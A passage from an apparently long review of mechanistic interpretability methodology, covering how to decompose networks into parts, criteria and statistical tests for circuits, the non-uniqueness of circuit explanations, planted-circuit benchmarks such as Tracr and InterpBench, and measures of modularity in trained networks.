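| 2 | Always 0 | Copies P |
| 3 | Copies the input | Copies Q |

In the first context, switching off P changes the output from 1 to 0 when the input is 1. In the second, switching on P produces the output. In the third, P becomes active whenever the input produces the output. P therefore meets every condition if each experiment is run in a different context. Yet the input never affects the output through P, because P does not depend on the input in the first two contexts and the output does not depend on P in the third.

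We could avoid this by running all the experiments in one context, since P doesn't pass them all in any single context. This advice is useful for anyone who ablates a head on one set of prompts and patches it on another. Baumgartner and Casini also recommend holding the other path fixed and checking whether the input still affects the output.

Keeping the context fixed doesn't help with the copying network from the dispute about dormant pathways. The misleading direction gets stronger as the input rises, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changed the output to 5. Removing the direction on an input of 5 changes the activities from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5). The output is twice the second activity plus the third, so it falls from 5 to 0.

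The direction therefore meets all four conditions, although the number reaches the output through the third unit. We could exclude the direction by requiring each unit's activity to stay within its usual range, because the second unit is 0 on every input and so could not be changed. But this requirement assumes that units, rather than directions, are the right parts to check.

### Where to divide a system

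Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no principled way to choose how to divide a system into parts. One example is a neuron, which releases chemicals called neurotransmitters at one end when it is exposed to them at the other. Textbooks explain this by describing channels in the neuron's membrane that open in turn and let charged particles in. Franklin-Hall offers a rival explanation that divides the neuron into four large chunks. The neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters.

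Everything in this explanation is true, and each step is causal. But it seems to explain hardly anything, and Franklin-Hall can't find a rule that excludes it.

Craver's four conditions for real parts, which Weiskopf applied to attentional gates, don't exclude arbitrary parts such as quarters of a neuron. Independent instruments can detect a quarter's properties as well as a channel's, an experimenter can manipulate a quarter, and the quarters exist in healthy neurons. The remaining condition, that a part should have stable properties, excludes little, because most things are stable in some respect. If we demand the most stable parts, we end up with the particles of basic physics. Franklin-Hall suggests a compromise, in which the properties that matter must be stable wherever the whole behaviour is. The quarters meet this condition too, because each one transmits the signal whenever the neuron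 works.

Mutual manipulability fails for the same reason. Changing one quarter of the neuron can change what the neuron does, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes every quarter. Another answer is to accept whichever parts competent scientists use. Franklin-Hall objects that this only reports what scientists do, and compares it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

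By Cummins's standard, an analysis is interesting if it explains a sophisticated capacity by simpler and different ones. Dividing a neuron into quarters doesn't do this, because each quarter has much the same capacity as the whole neuron, which is to pass on a signal. The textbook explanation in terms of ion channels does, and it also predicts what will happen if we block one type of channel. An explanation of a language model that divided its layers into four blocks would have the same weakness as dividing the neuron into quarters.

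However, Cummins's standard ranks explanations without giving a rule for finding parts. If we prefer whichever explanation predicts the most, we will have to prefer a description of every atom, or of every weight in a network. Franklin-Hall makes a similar argument against mechanists who want to stop at larger parts. If breaking a system into parts improves an explanation, it isn't obvious why breaking those parts down further wouldn't improve it again.

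### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who look for circuits in language models usually choose the parts by convention. For instance, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats attention heads and MLPs as the parts and the links between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the output.

To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to replace the activity that edges outside the circuit would have carried. They can use zeros, or activity from a similar input that lacks the key information. For example, a model given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. Researchers can take the replacement activity from the same sentence with 1901 instead of 1973, for which any number above 01 would be correct.

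Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for judging such circuits when they studied indirect object identification. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates them in a more general setting. Let M be the network, C the circuit, F the score on the task, and C∖K the circuit with a set of parts K removed.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every set K of parts of the circuit, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K).
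- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of its other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the score a lot.

The simplest example with a backup has two parts, a and b, both equal to 1. The output is the larger of the two, and removing a part sets that part's value to 0.

| Parts removed | Whole network | Circuit with only a | Circuit with a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
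| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only a is faithful, because it gives 1 as the network does. It is also minimal, because removing a changes its output. But it is incomplete, because if a is removed, the circuit gives 0 while the network still gives 1 through b. Someone who checked only faithfulness would conclude that a alone produces the output and would miss b.

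The circuit with both parts, a and b, passes all three tests. It is faithful and complete because it is the whole network. It is minimal because, once either part is removed, removing the other changes the output from 1 to 0. Language models can have backups too. When a researcher removes one part, others sometimes compensate, which is known as self-repair.

Checking completeness exactly takes a lot of computation, because a circuit with 20 parts has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) subsets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that it isn't always possible to satisfy all three criteria at once.

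None of the three criteria assigns a function to a particular part. A circuit could meet all three without showing which part determines the order of the names and which part copies one of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is more informative about this because it compares the effect of changing a part with the effect a specific algorithm predicts.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced the search through subsets with three statistical tests. One, the equivalence test, checks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other equally often. Another, the independence test, removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of the remaining model are statistically related to the full model's. If they are, something outside the circuit still carries information relevant to the task.

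The test for minimality removes one edge of the circuit at a time and measures how much the score changes. It compares this change with the effect of removing edges from random paths that have been added to the circuit and are presumably useless. An edge is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing these edges does.

Researchers tested two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand and four found in trained models. Of these four, one repeats patterns from earlier in the text (induction), one does the greater-than task with years, and one completes documentation for computer code (docstring).

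| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built by hand | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object identification | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

An appendix to the paper gives a different minimality result for the docstring circuit, but even so, no circuit found in a trained model passed all three tests. Shi and colleagues add that these circuits are far from random selections of edges, and that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The circuits therefore seem to contain much of what the tasks require, but they also include unnecessary edges and omit some useful ones.

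Passing a test is limited evidence that a circuit is ideal, because each test starts by assuming that it is and rejects this only if the data clearly contradict it. A test with few examples is therefore easier to pass. The minimality test also requires stronger evidence to judge any one edge unnecessary when it examines more edges.

The tests also can't handle simple redundancy. Suppose that a and b are always equal, that their shared value varies between inputs, and that the score is the output. The circuit with only a fails the independence test because b alone produces the same scores. The circuit with both fails the minimality test because removing either one changes nothing. Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality accepts the second circuit, which seems the better verdict.

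### Explanatory faithfulness

A circuit is faithful in the sense above if it produces the right outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this behavioural faithfulness. They propose a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which measures how closely the intermediate activity that an explanation predicts at each layer matches the network's own over some range of inputs.

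Cummins's two multiplying machines show the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. One calculates 13 × 12 by partial products, first getting 26 and 130, then adding them to make 156. The other adds 12 thirteen times, getting 12, 24, 36 and so on up to 156. An explanation by partial products is behaviourally faithful to both machines because it gives the output they both produce, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the first, because the second never calculates partial products.

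Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has one ideal explanation of this kind, its "ur-explanation", and that researchers should try to match it. If they are right, there is a correct way to divide up a network, but the definition gives no method for finding it. An explanation such as "this layer records whether the first pair matches" doesn't predict any activity until somebody translates it into numbers, so whether it matches the network's activity depends on which translations we allow. A complete copy of the network would also match its activity perfectly without helping anyone understand it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain.

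### Explanatory virtues

Researchers therefore need a way to choose between explanations that fit. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two research teams whose explanations of the same model both appeared valid but contradicted each other. It proposes judging explanations by a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

Some of these virtues concern how well an explanation fits data. Accuracy is the probability the explanation assigns to the data it was designed for, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. Co-explanation is how much better it accounts for many observations together than one by one. Other virtues, such as being consistent, making precise predictions, unifying different observations and appealing to general laws, belong to the explanation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation valid only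 if it is falsifiable and describes a chain of causes. Among valid explanations, they give most weight to fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose that an explanation of a neuron covers 100 inputs and assigns a probability of only 0.1 to what the neuron does on one of them. Adding an exception that raises this probability to 1 improves the fit by log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. But naming one input out of 100 takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the exception adds more bits than it saves and we should leave it out. This gives a principled reason to reject the earlier decomposition, which treated each of 100 inputs as a separate context.

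The calculation depends on the language we write the explanation in. If the language had a short name for the awkward input, the exception would lengthen the explanation less and might be worth adding. Similarly, the quarter-neuron explanation is very short in a language that has a word for quarters of neurons. Franklin-Hall's problem therefore remains, now as the problem of choosing a vocabulary, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how to measure simplicity is an open question.

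Fruitfulness is less vulnerable to this, since no choice of words will let us use the quarters to predict what happens when we block a channel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and falsifiability but poorly for fruitfulness, unification and general laws, partly because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and pay little attention to parts that several circuits share.

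### The criteria and the three requirements

Testing a part on one task can't show that it meets the dedication requirement, because the part may do something else on another task. The most these criteria can show about dedication is that a second part performs the same function.

| Criterion | Existence | Identification | Dedication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability and matched experiments | Support it | Support it once we have chosen the parts | No evidence |
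| Faithfulness | Supports it for the task as a whole | Ties the task to a circuit, but not each function to a part | No evidence |
| Completeness and independence | No further evidence | Show whether the circuit leaves out relevant parts | Can reveal a backup outside the circuit |
| Minimality | No further evidence | Excludes parts that contribute nothing | No evidence |
| Explanatory faithfulness | Supports it for each step | Supports it if we fix the translation in advance | No evidence |
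| Explanatory virtues | No direct evidence | Help us choose between rival sets of parts | No evidence |

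## Experiments on systems that can be searched or checked completely

A network with 100 connections has more than 10³⁰ possible circuits, because a circuit can include or omit each connection. Researchers who find a circuit that passes their tests usually can't check whether others would pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in networks small enough for a program to try most of the possibilities.

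Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether the accepted tests single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. The term comes from statistics. If we can measure only the sum of two quantities, and it is always 10, no amount of data will tell us whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, so the quantities are not identifiable. Similarly, an explanation is not identifiable if an incompatible one passes the same tests. They count two explanations of a behaviour as incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

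### Two ways to explain an XOR network

XOR is a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. We can build it from simpler gates. OR outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0, and NAND outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, so XOR is 1 exactly when OR and NAND are both 1. We could also use their opposites, NOR and AND, since XOR is 1 exactly when both are 0.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Explaining how it does so requires identifying which logic gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

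One strategy starts with the circuit. This network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep. The researchers ran each possible circuit with everything else removed and called it perfect if it got every answer right. They then searched the perfect circuits layer by layer for gates that matched each neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

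The other strategy starts with the algorithm. The researchers wrote two formulas for XOR and tried to map their intermediate gates onto every possible set of neurons. They tested each mapping with interchange interventions and called it perfect if the network always gave the output that the formula predicted. Both formulas had perfect mappings, 159 in total, even though the researchers counted only minimal ones, which leaves out any mapping that another contains.

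### What the explanations disagree about

An appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, which shows how such large numbers can arise. In this circuit, one neuron in the first layer becomes less active as more of the inputs are 1. To treat this neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold and count activity above it as 1 and activity below it as 0, and two different thresholds work.

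| Inputs | Neuron's activity | Value with threshold −0.003 | Value with threshold 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

A second neuron behaves the same way. In half of the interpretations, therefore, the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR, and in the other half the roles are swapped. This disagreement seems to come mostly from allowing only logic gates. Each neuron roughly counts how many inputs are 1, and either gate applies a threshold that discards part of that count.

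Other interpretations differ only about situations that never arise. In some of them, the two neurons that feed the output are never both 0, so the rule for the output can be either that it is 1 when the first neuron is 0, or that it is 1 when the first is 0 and the second is 1. These rules would disagree only if both neurons were 0. If we treat interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input, the 24 reduce to six.

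The same is probably true of many of the 45,543 explanations of the first network. Some of its 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect, because a perfect circuit doesn't have to be minimal. The search for interpretations compares gates with recorded activity, without intervening on any neuron.

Starting from the algorithm is more demanding. In the network with the 24-interpretation circuit, only four of 56 formulas for XOR had a perfect mapping, and these four had twelve mappings in total. Starting from circuits gave 114,230 interpretations of the same network. Twelve is still too many to meet the identification requirement. For example, one of the formulas computes OR as an intermediate step, and we can place this OR in either of two neurons and still pass the tests. We therefore can't determine from the tests which neuron computes it, or whether both do.

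### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of exactly one circuit. The counts from the searches that started from circuits are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

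They also trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, expecting that this would leave less room for alternative explanations. The number of explanations fell between one gate and four, but didn't change significantly after that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things at once, though computing four gates is far simpler than what they do.

Training the networks more precisely made little difference. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

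Finally, the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers had 128 neurons, too many to search, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the early layers could continue into any of these, so if the early layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209. The result shows that the problem isn't limited to logic gates. It is weaker evidence that the problem occurs in larger networks, because the part they searched was as small as the other networks.

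### Several circuits in language models

These networks can be criticised as toys, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one every time.

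They conclude that the model has no unique mechanism for the task, but some of their results suggest a small shared core with many interchangeable additions, at least for the task as a whole. In 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Yet those 11 edges alone were enough to choose the correct name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them were enough 86.7% of the time. Removing these three edges lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. The researchers found good circuits without the three edges only after splitting the task in two by the order in which the names appear.

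Their test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when the circuits only had to get the name right, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. A stricter test therefore makes the circuits more alike, though they can still differ in most of their edges.

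An exhaustive search is possible in a language model if it covers only a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model questions that require an intermediate step. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but the model must identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step. This often changed the model's answer, for example from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

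Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases, across three models. In 17 of these cases, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each produce this effect alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases in which the model's confidence in its answer had been fairly low, but only 4 of the 13 in which it had been high. Yavuz chose the threshold between these groups after seeing some of the results. When confidence is low, a small change is enough to switch the model's preference, and many neurons could produce that change. So the result doesn't show that two separate sets of neurons normally perform the same function.

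Researchers who choose different settings can disagree even more. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 Small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. Circuits of the same size agreed with each other more than random ones would, so they were not arbitrary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that small changes to the data or settings can give very different circuits. This problem differs from the one in the XOR networks, because different settings amount to different tests, but both leave researchers with more than one answer about where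 the function is.

### Stricter tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the right interventions can sometimes make an explanation identifiable. In its example, two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. As in the earlier example of a backup, either part alone makes a faithful circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A and B are interchangeable. But if the input is 0, forcing either part to be 1 changes the output to 1, and a circuit that leaves out that part wrongly predicts no change.

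| Intervention when the input is 0 | Network's output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts predicts both results. Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so it makes sense to try as many as possible. In this example, however, we knew which interventions would help. The 159 mappings of the XOR network had already passed every interchange intervention the test required.

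Another response is to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs, instead of testing it only on a sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using software for verifying neural networks. In image classifiers, they found that circuits identified by sampling could become unfaithful after even tiny changes to the input.

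They also distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It has six components, whose values are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The second and third components cancel out, as do the fourth and fifth, so the output always equals x₂.

| Components in the circuit | Kind of minimality | Meaning |
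|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks the circuit |
| 1, 2, 3 | Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| 2, 4 | Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| 1 | Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller |

The five subset-minimal circuits are component 1 alone and the four that pair component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5. Component 1 alone is the smallest circuit, so the strictest standard picks out a single explanation here. That explanation isn't very good, because changing component 2 changes the network's output, which someone who knew only about component 1 wouldn't expect.

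*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the instability of circuits more directly by guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same if the dataset used to find it changes only within certain limits. This makes the result repeatable, but another method might still consistently find a different circuit.

### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations must be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that makes this possible. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of Wu and colleagues' defence in the dispute about dormant pathways as taking this view. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

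The comparison with physics is reassuring only if the rival explanations make the same predictions. In the network with A and B, someone who knew only the circuit with A would be wrong about what happens when A is removed. That error would affect their attempts to control the network, so it should worry pragmatists too.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each network's activity should resemble the activity of the other's variants about as closely as it resembles the activity of its own variants. They first tried this on transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sorted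 the numbers, and others counted to find duplicates. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

For indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva relied on earlier researchers' circuits to decide which parts didn't matter. If those circuits aren't unique, the scores may depend on which ones were used.

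None of these results counts against the existence requirement. A network with thousands of explanations may still have parts that compute the intermediate steps, but it is difficult to identify which parts they are.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Researchers can also try these methods on a system whose parts and functions engineers already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulator that tracks all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and the voltage on every wire. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

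In one experiment, researchers removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked which games would still run. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, although the chip's designers had given them much simpler jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that any game can use. A neuroscientist who found a brain region necessary for only one behaviour might conclude that the region was responsible for that behaviour. Applied to the chip, the same reasoning would wrongly identify some transistors as specific to Donkey Kong.

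Suppose, for example, that a chip adds binary numbers, and one of its parts carries a 1 into the next column. One program computes 01 + 01 = 10, which needs a carry. Another computes 01 + 10 = 11, which doesn't. If we remove the part, the first program gets 00 but the second still gets 11. The part seems to belong to the first program, but its function is to carry. A researcher who ablates a language model's attention heads on only a few tasks could make the same mistake.

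*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), a paper about tinnitus, reports that each method produced results much like those in real neuroscience, but that none explained how the processor works. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) mentions the objection that a brain is not a computer, so the methods might work better on brains. This objection hardly applies to artificial neural networks, since they are computer programs. A better objection is that a chip reuses the same few circuits for everything, whereas a network may have more specialised parts, but we would have to find out whether it does.

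The chip's designers gave it parts for particular functions, so it easily meets the existence requirement. Failing to locate a function with these methods is therefore weak evidence that the function has no location.

### Planted circuits

Researchers can also build a neural network to carry out a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares earlier interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to look at any familiar object.

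Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the programs that Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. So even here, many of the recovered programs behaved correctly but differed from the originals, though some of the differences may have been trivial.

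Compiled networks are quite unlike ordinary ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to contain known circuits. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 transformers, of which 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr and one follows a simplified algorithm for indirect object identification.

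To plant a circuit, researchers first choose which attention head or MLP should carry out each step of the program. During training, they make the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and adjust the network's weights until the outputs agree. This isn't enough by itself, because other parts may still affect the output. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2 and the chosen part of the network holds 3x. Two other parts hold x and −x, and the network adds all three and then adds 2. With x = 1, the program and the network both output 5. If we replace the chosen part's activity with its activity for x = 4, the network outputs 14, which matches the program under the same intervention. If we instead replace the activity of the part that holds x, the network outputs 8, even though that part corresponds to no step of the program.

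| Part replaced | Sum | Output | Output the program predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Part that holds 3x | 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Part that holds x | 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 | 8 | 5 |

The network passes the test on the chosen part but fails in the last row, where a part outside the circuit changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such changes. They trained their 16 main models until they all passed every test of both kinds on held-out inputs.

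They then compared several methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which nodes to keep. The difference between the two had been much less clear in an earlier comparison on ordinary models. Edge attribution patching, which saves time by estimating each edge's effect from gradients, performed poorly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC. The choice of method therefore matters a good deal, even when there is a definite circuit to find.

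### From planted circuits to ordinary networks

If a method recovers planted circuits, we should trust it more on an ordinary network that has a circuit of the same kind. But its success doesn't show that ordinary networks have such circuits. The transformers in InterpBench have a part for each step because their training penalised other arrangements. Ordinary training scores only the outputs, so a network that spreads a step over many parts, or does it twice, can score just as well. Chen and colleagues make the related complaint that benchmarks of this kind are built on the assumption that there is one correct mechanism.

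The planted networks are also a limited test of the dedication requirement. Each performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues say that they have too few features to show superposition. A method could therefore do well on all of them and still fail on a network whose parts have several functions.

Planted circuits also can't be used to measure how often a method finds a circuit where none exists. This requires networks that lack the relevant structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

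The paper reports a similar test of BERT, a language model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer to predict whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layers of 100 copies of the model with random weights. In a test with parts of speech, only the middle layers of the real model gave significantly better predictions than the random copies. The random copies hadn't learned anything about films or grammar, so much of the information the classifiers used must have come from the words themselves.

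The classifiers show only what information is present, which is not enough to establish a circuit. But Sutter and colleagues used interventions, and their translations also found the algorithm for indirect object identification in random networks. A fairer benchmark for circuits would include networks with two planted circuits for the same task and networks with none, to test whether a method can distinguish them.

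## Whether trained networks divide into functional modules

Researchers don't plant circuits in ordinary networks, so they have had to measure whether these networks divide into parts. One question is whether the neurons form clusters, with strong connections inside each cluster and weak connections to the rest of the network. The other is whether different clusters do different jobs.

A network's wiring can form clusters that don't perform different functions. Suppose we train two image classifiers separately on the same task, then combine them into one network by averaging their outputs. The wiring divides almost perfectly into two clusters, because the classifiers connect only at the averaging step, but both clusters do the same job.

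### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured clustering with the normalised cut, or n-cut. They considered only the size of each weight and ignored its sign. For a division into clusters X₁ to X_k,

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

W(X) is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster X, and vol(X) is the sum of the connection weights of each neuron in X. For example, if two clusters each have a vol of 10 and the connections between them have a total weight of 1, the n-cut is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. A low n-cut roughly corresponds to near-decomposability in a network's weights.

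If we divided a network into k equal clusters at random, about (k − 1)/k of each cluster's connection weight would go to other clusters, so the n-cut would be about k − 1. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters, so a random division would score about 11. They searched for good divisions with spectral clustering, an approximate method, because finding the best division is too hard in general. Before training, the divisions they found in their simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

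Training usually lowered the n-cut, but it also makes some weights much larger than others, and a few large weights can create clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times and clustered each shuffled version. If the original network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions, the arrangement of the weights must explain the difference, because each layer's weights have the same values.

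The results depended on the training method and the type of network. The simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small pictures of digits or clothes. They were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles if training included dropout, which switches off random neurons, or pruning, which removes small weights. Medium-sized convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were typically no more clusterable than their shuffles unless training included both. Larger image classifiers trained by other researchers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

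Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same and the task was to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the task was to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing each half separately first. The results support the hypothesis only weakly, because networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles but did not have lower n-cuts.

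The n-cut also treats neurons as the parts, so it can miss a division between directions. Consider a network that copies two numbers, a and b, through two neurons that simply add up their inputs. If one neuron carries a and the other carries b, the n-cut for two clusters is 0. Now suppose that the neurons instead compute

first neuron = 0.6a + 0.8b
second neuron = 0.8a − 0.6b

We can recover a as 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second, and b as 0.8 × first − 0.6 × second. The new network has the same outputs, and a and b still have their own directions. But every input now connects to both neurons, and the best division into two clusters has an n-cut of 0.86, not far below the 1 expected by chance. A high n-cut is therefore weak evidence that a network's functions have no separate locations.

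### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters like these have distinct functions. They grouped the neurons of image classifiers either by their weights or by how correlated their activities were. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

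One test was to switch off a group of neurons and measure how much accuracy fell. Another was to search for a single image that strongly excites the whole group, which should be easier if its neurons respond to related things. A third was to check whether switching off the group reduced accuracy on some classes of image much more than on others. Each score below would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and a higher score means that more clusters stood out than expected by chance. The clusters were based on the weights of the whole network.

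| Network | Loss of accuracy | Response to a single image | Harm to particular classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 1.46 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.72 | 0.49 |

An unusual number of clusters were important, and their neurons tended to respond to the same images. With one exception in this table, the clusters weren't specific to a class. A few extreme clusters can make the scores high. In the network for small photographs, more clusters than expected were very important, but the typical cluster was less important than a random group of neurons.

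The lack of class-specific clusters is not a strong objection to functional modules, because one module could serve several classes. Removing a cluster that detects fur, for example, would make the network worse at recognising cats, dogs and bears. The bigger limitation is that Hod and colleagues' method doesn't determine what any cluster does, so the results don't meet the identification requirement.

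### Searching for the weights behind a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a subtask and then looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network and trained a mask to keep as few weights as possible, setting the rest to zero, while the network still performed the subtask. They could then invert the mask to remove only the weights the subtask needed. If no other subtask uses those weights, the network should still perform the other subtasks.

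In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, giving only the last two digits of each answer. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two operations shared more weights in the layers nearest the input and output than in the middle layers, which suggests some specialisation.

In another experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, each pair with its own inputs and outputs. An engineer might build one adder and use it for both pairs. The table shows the results for a simple feedforward network.

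| Weights kept | Accuracy on the first pair | Accuracy on the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first pair | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first pair | 20% | 94% |

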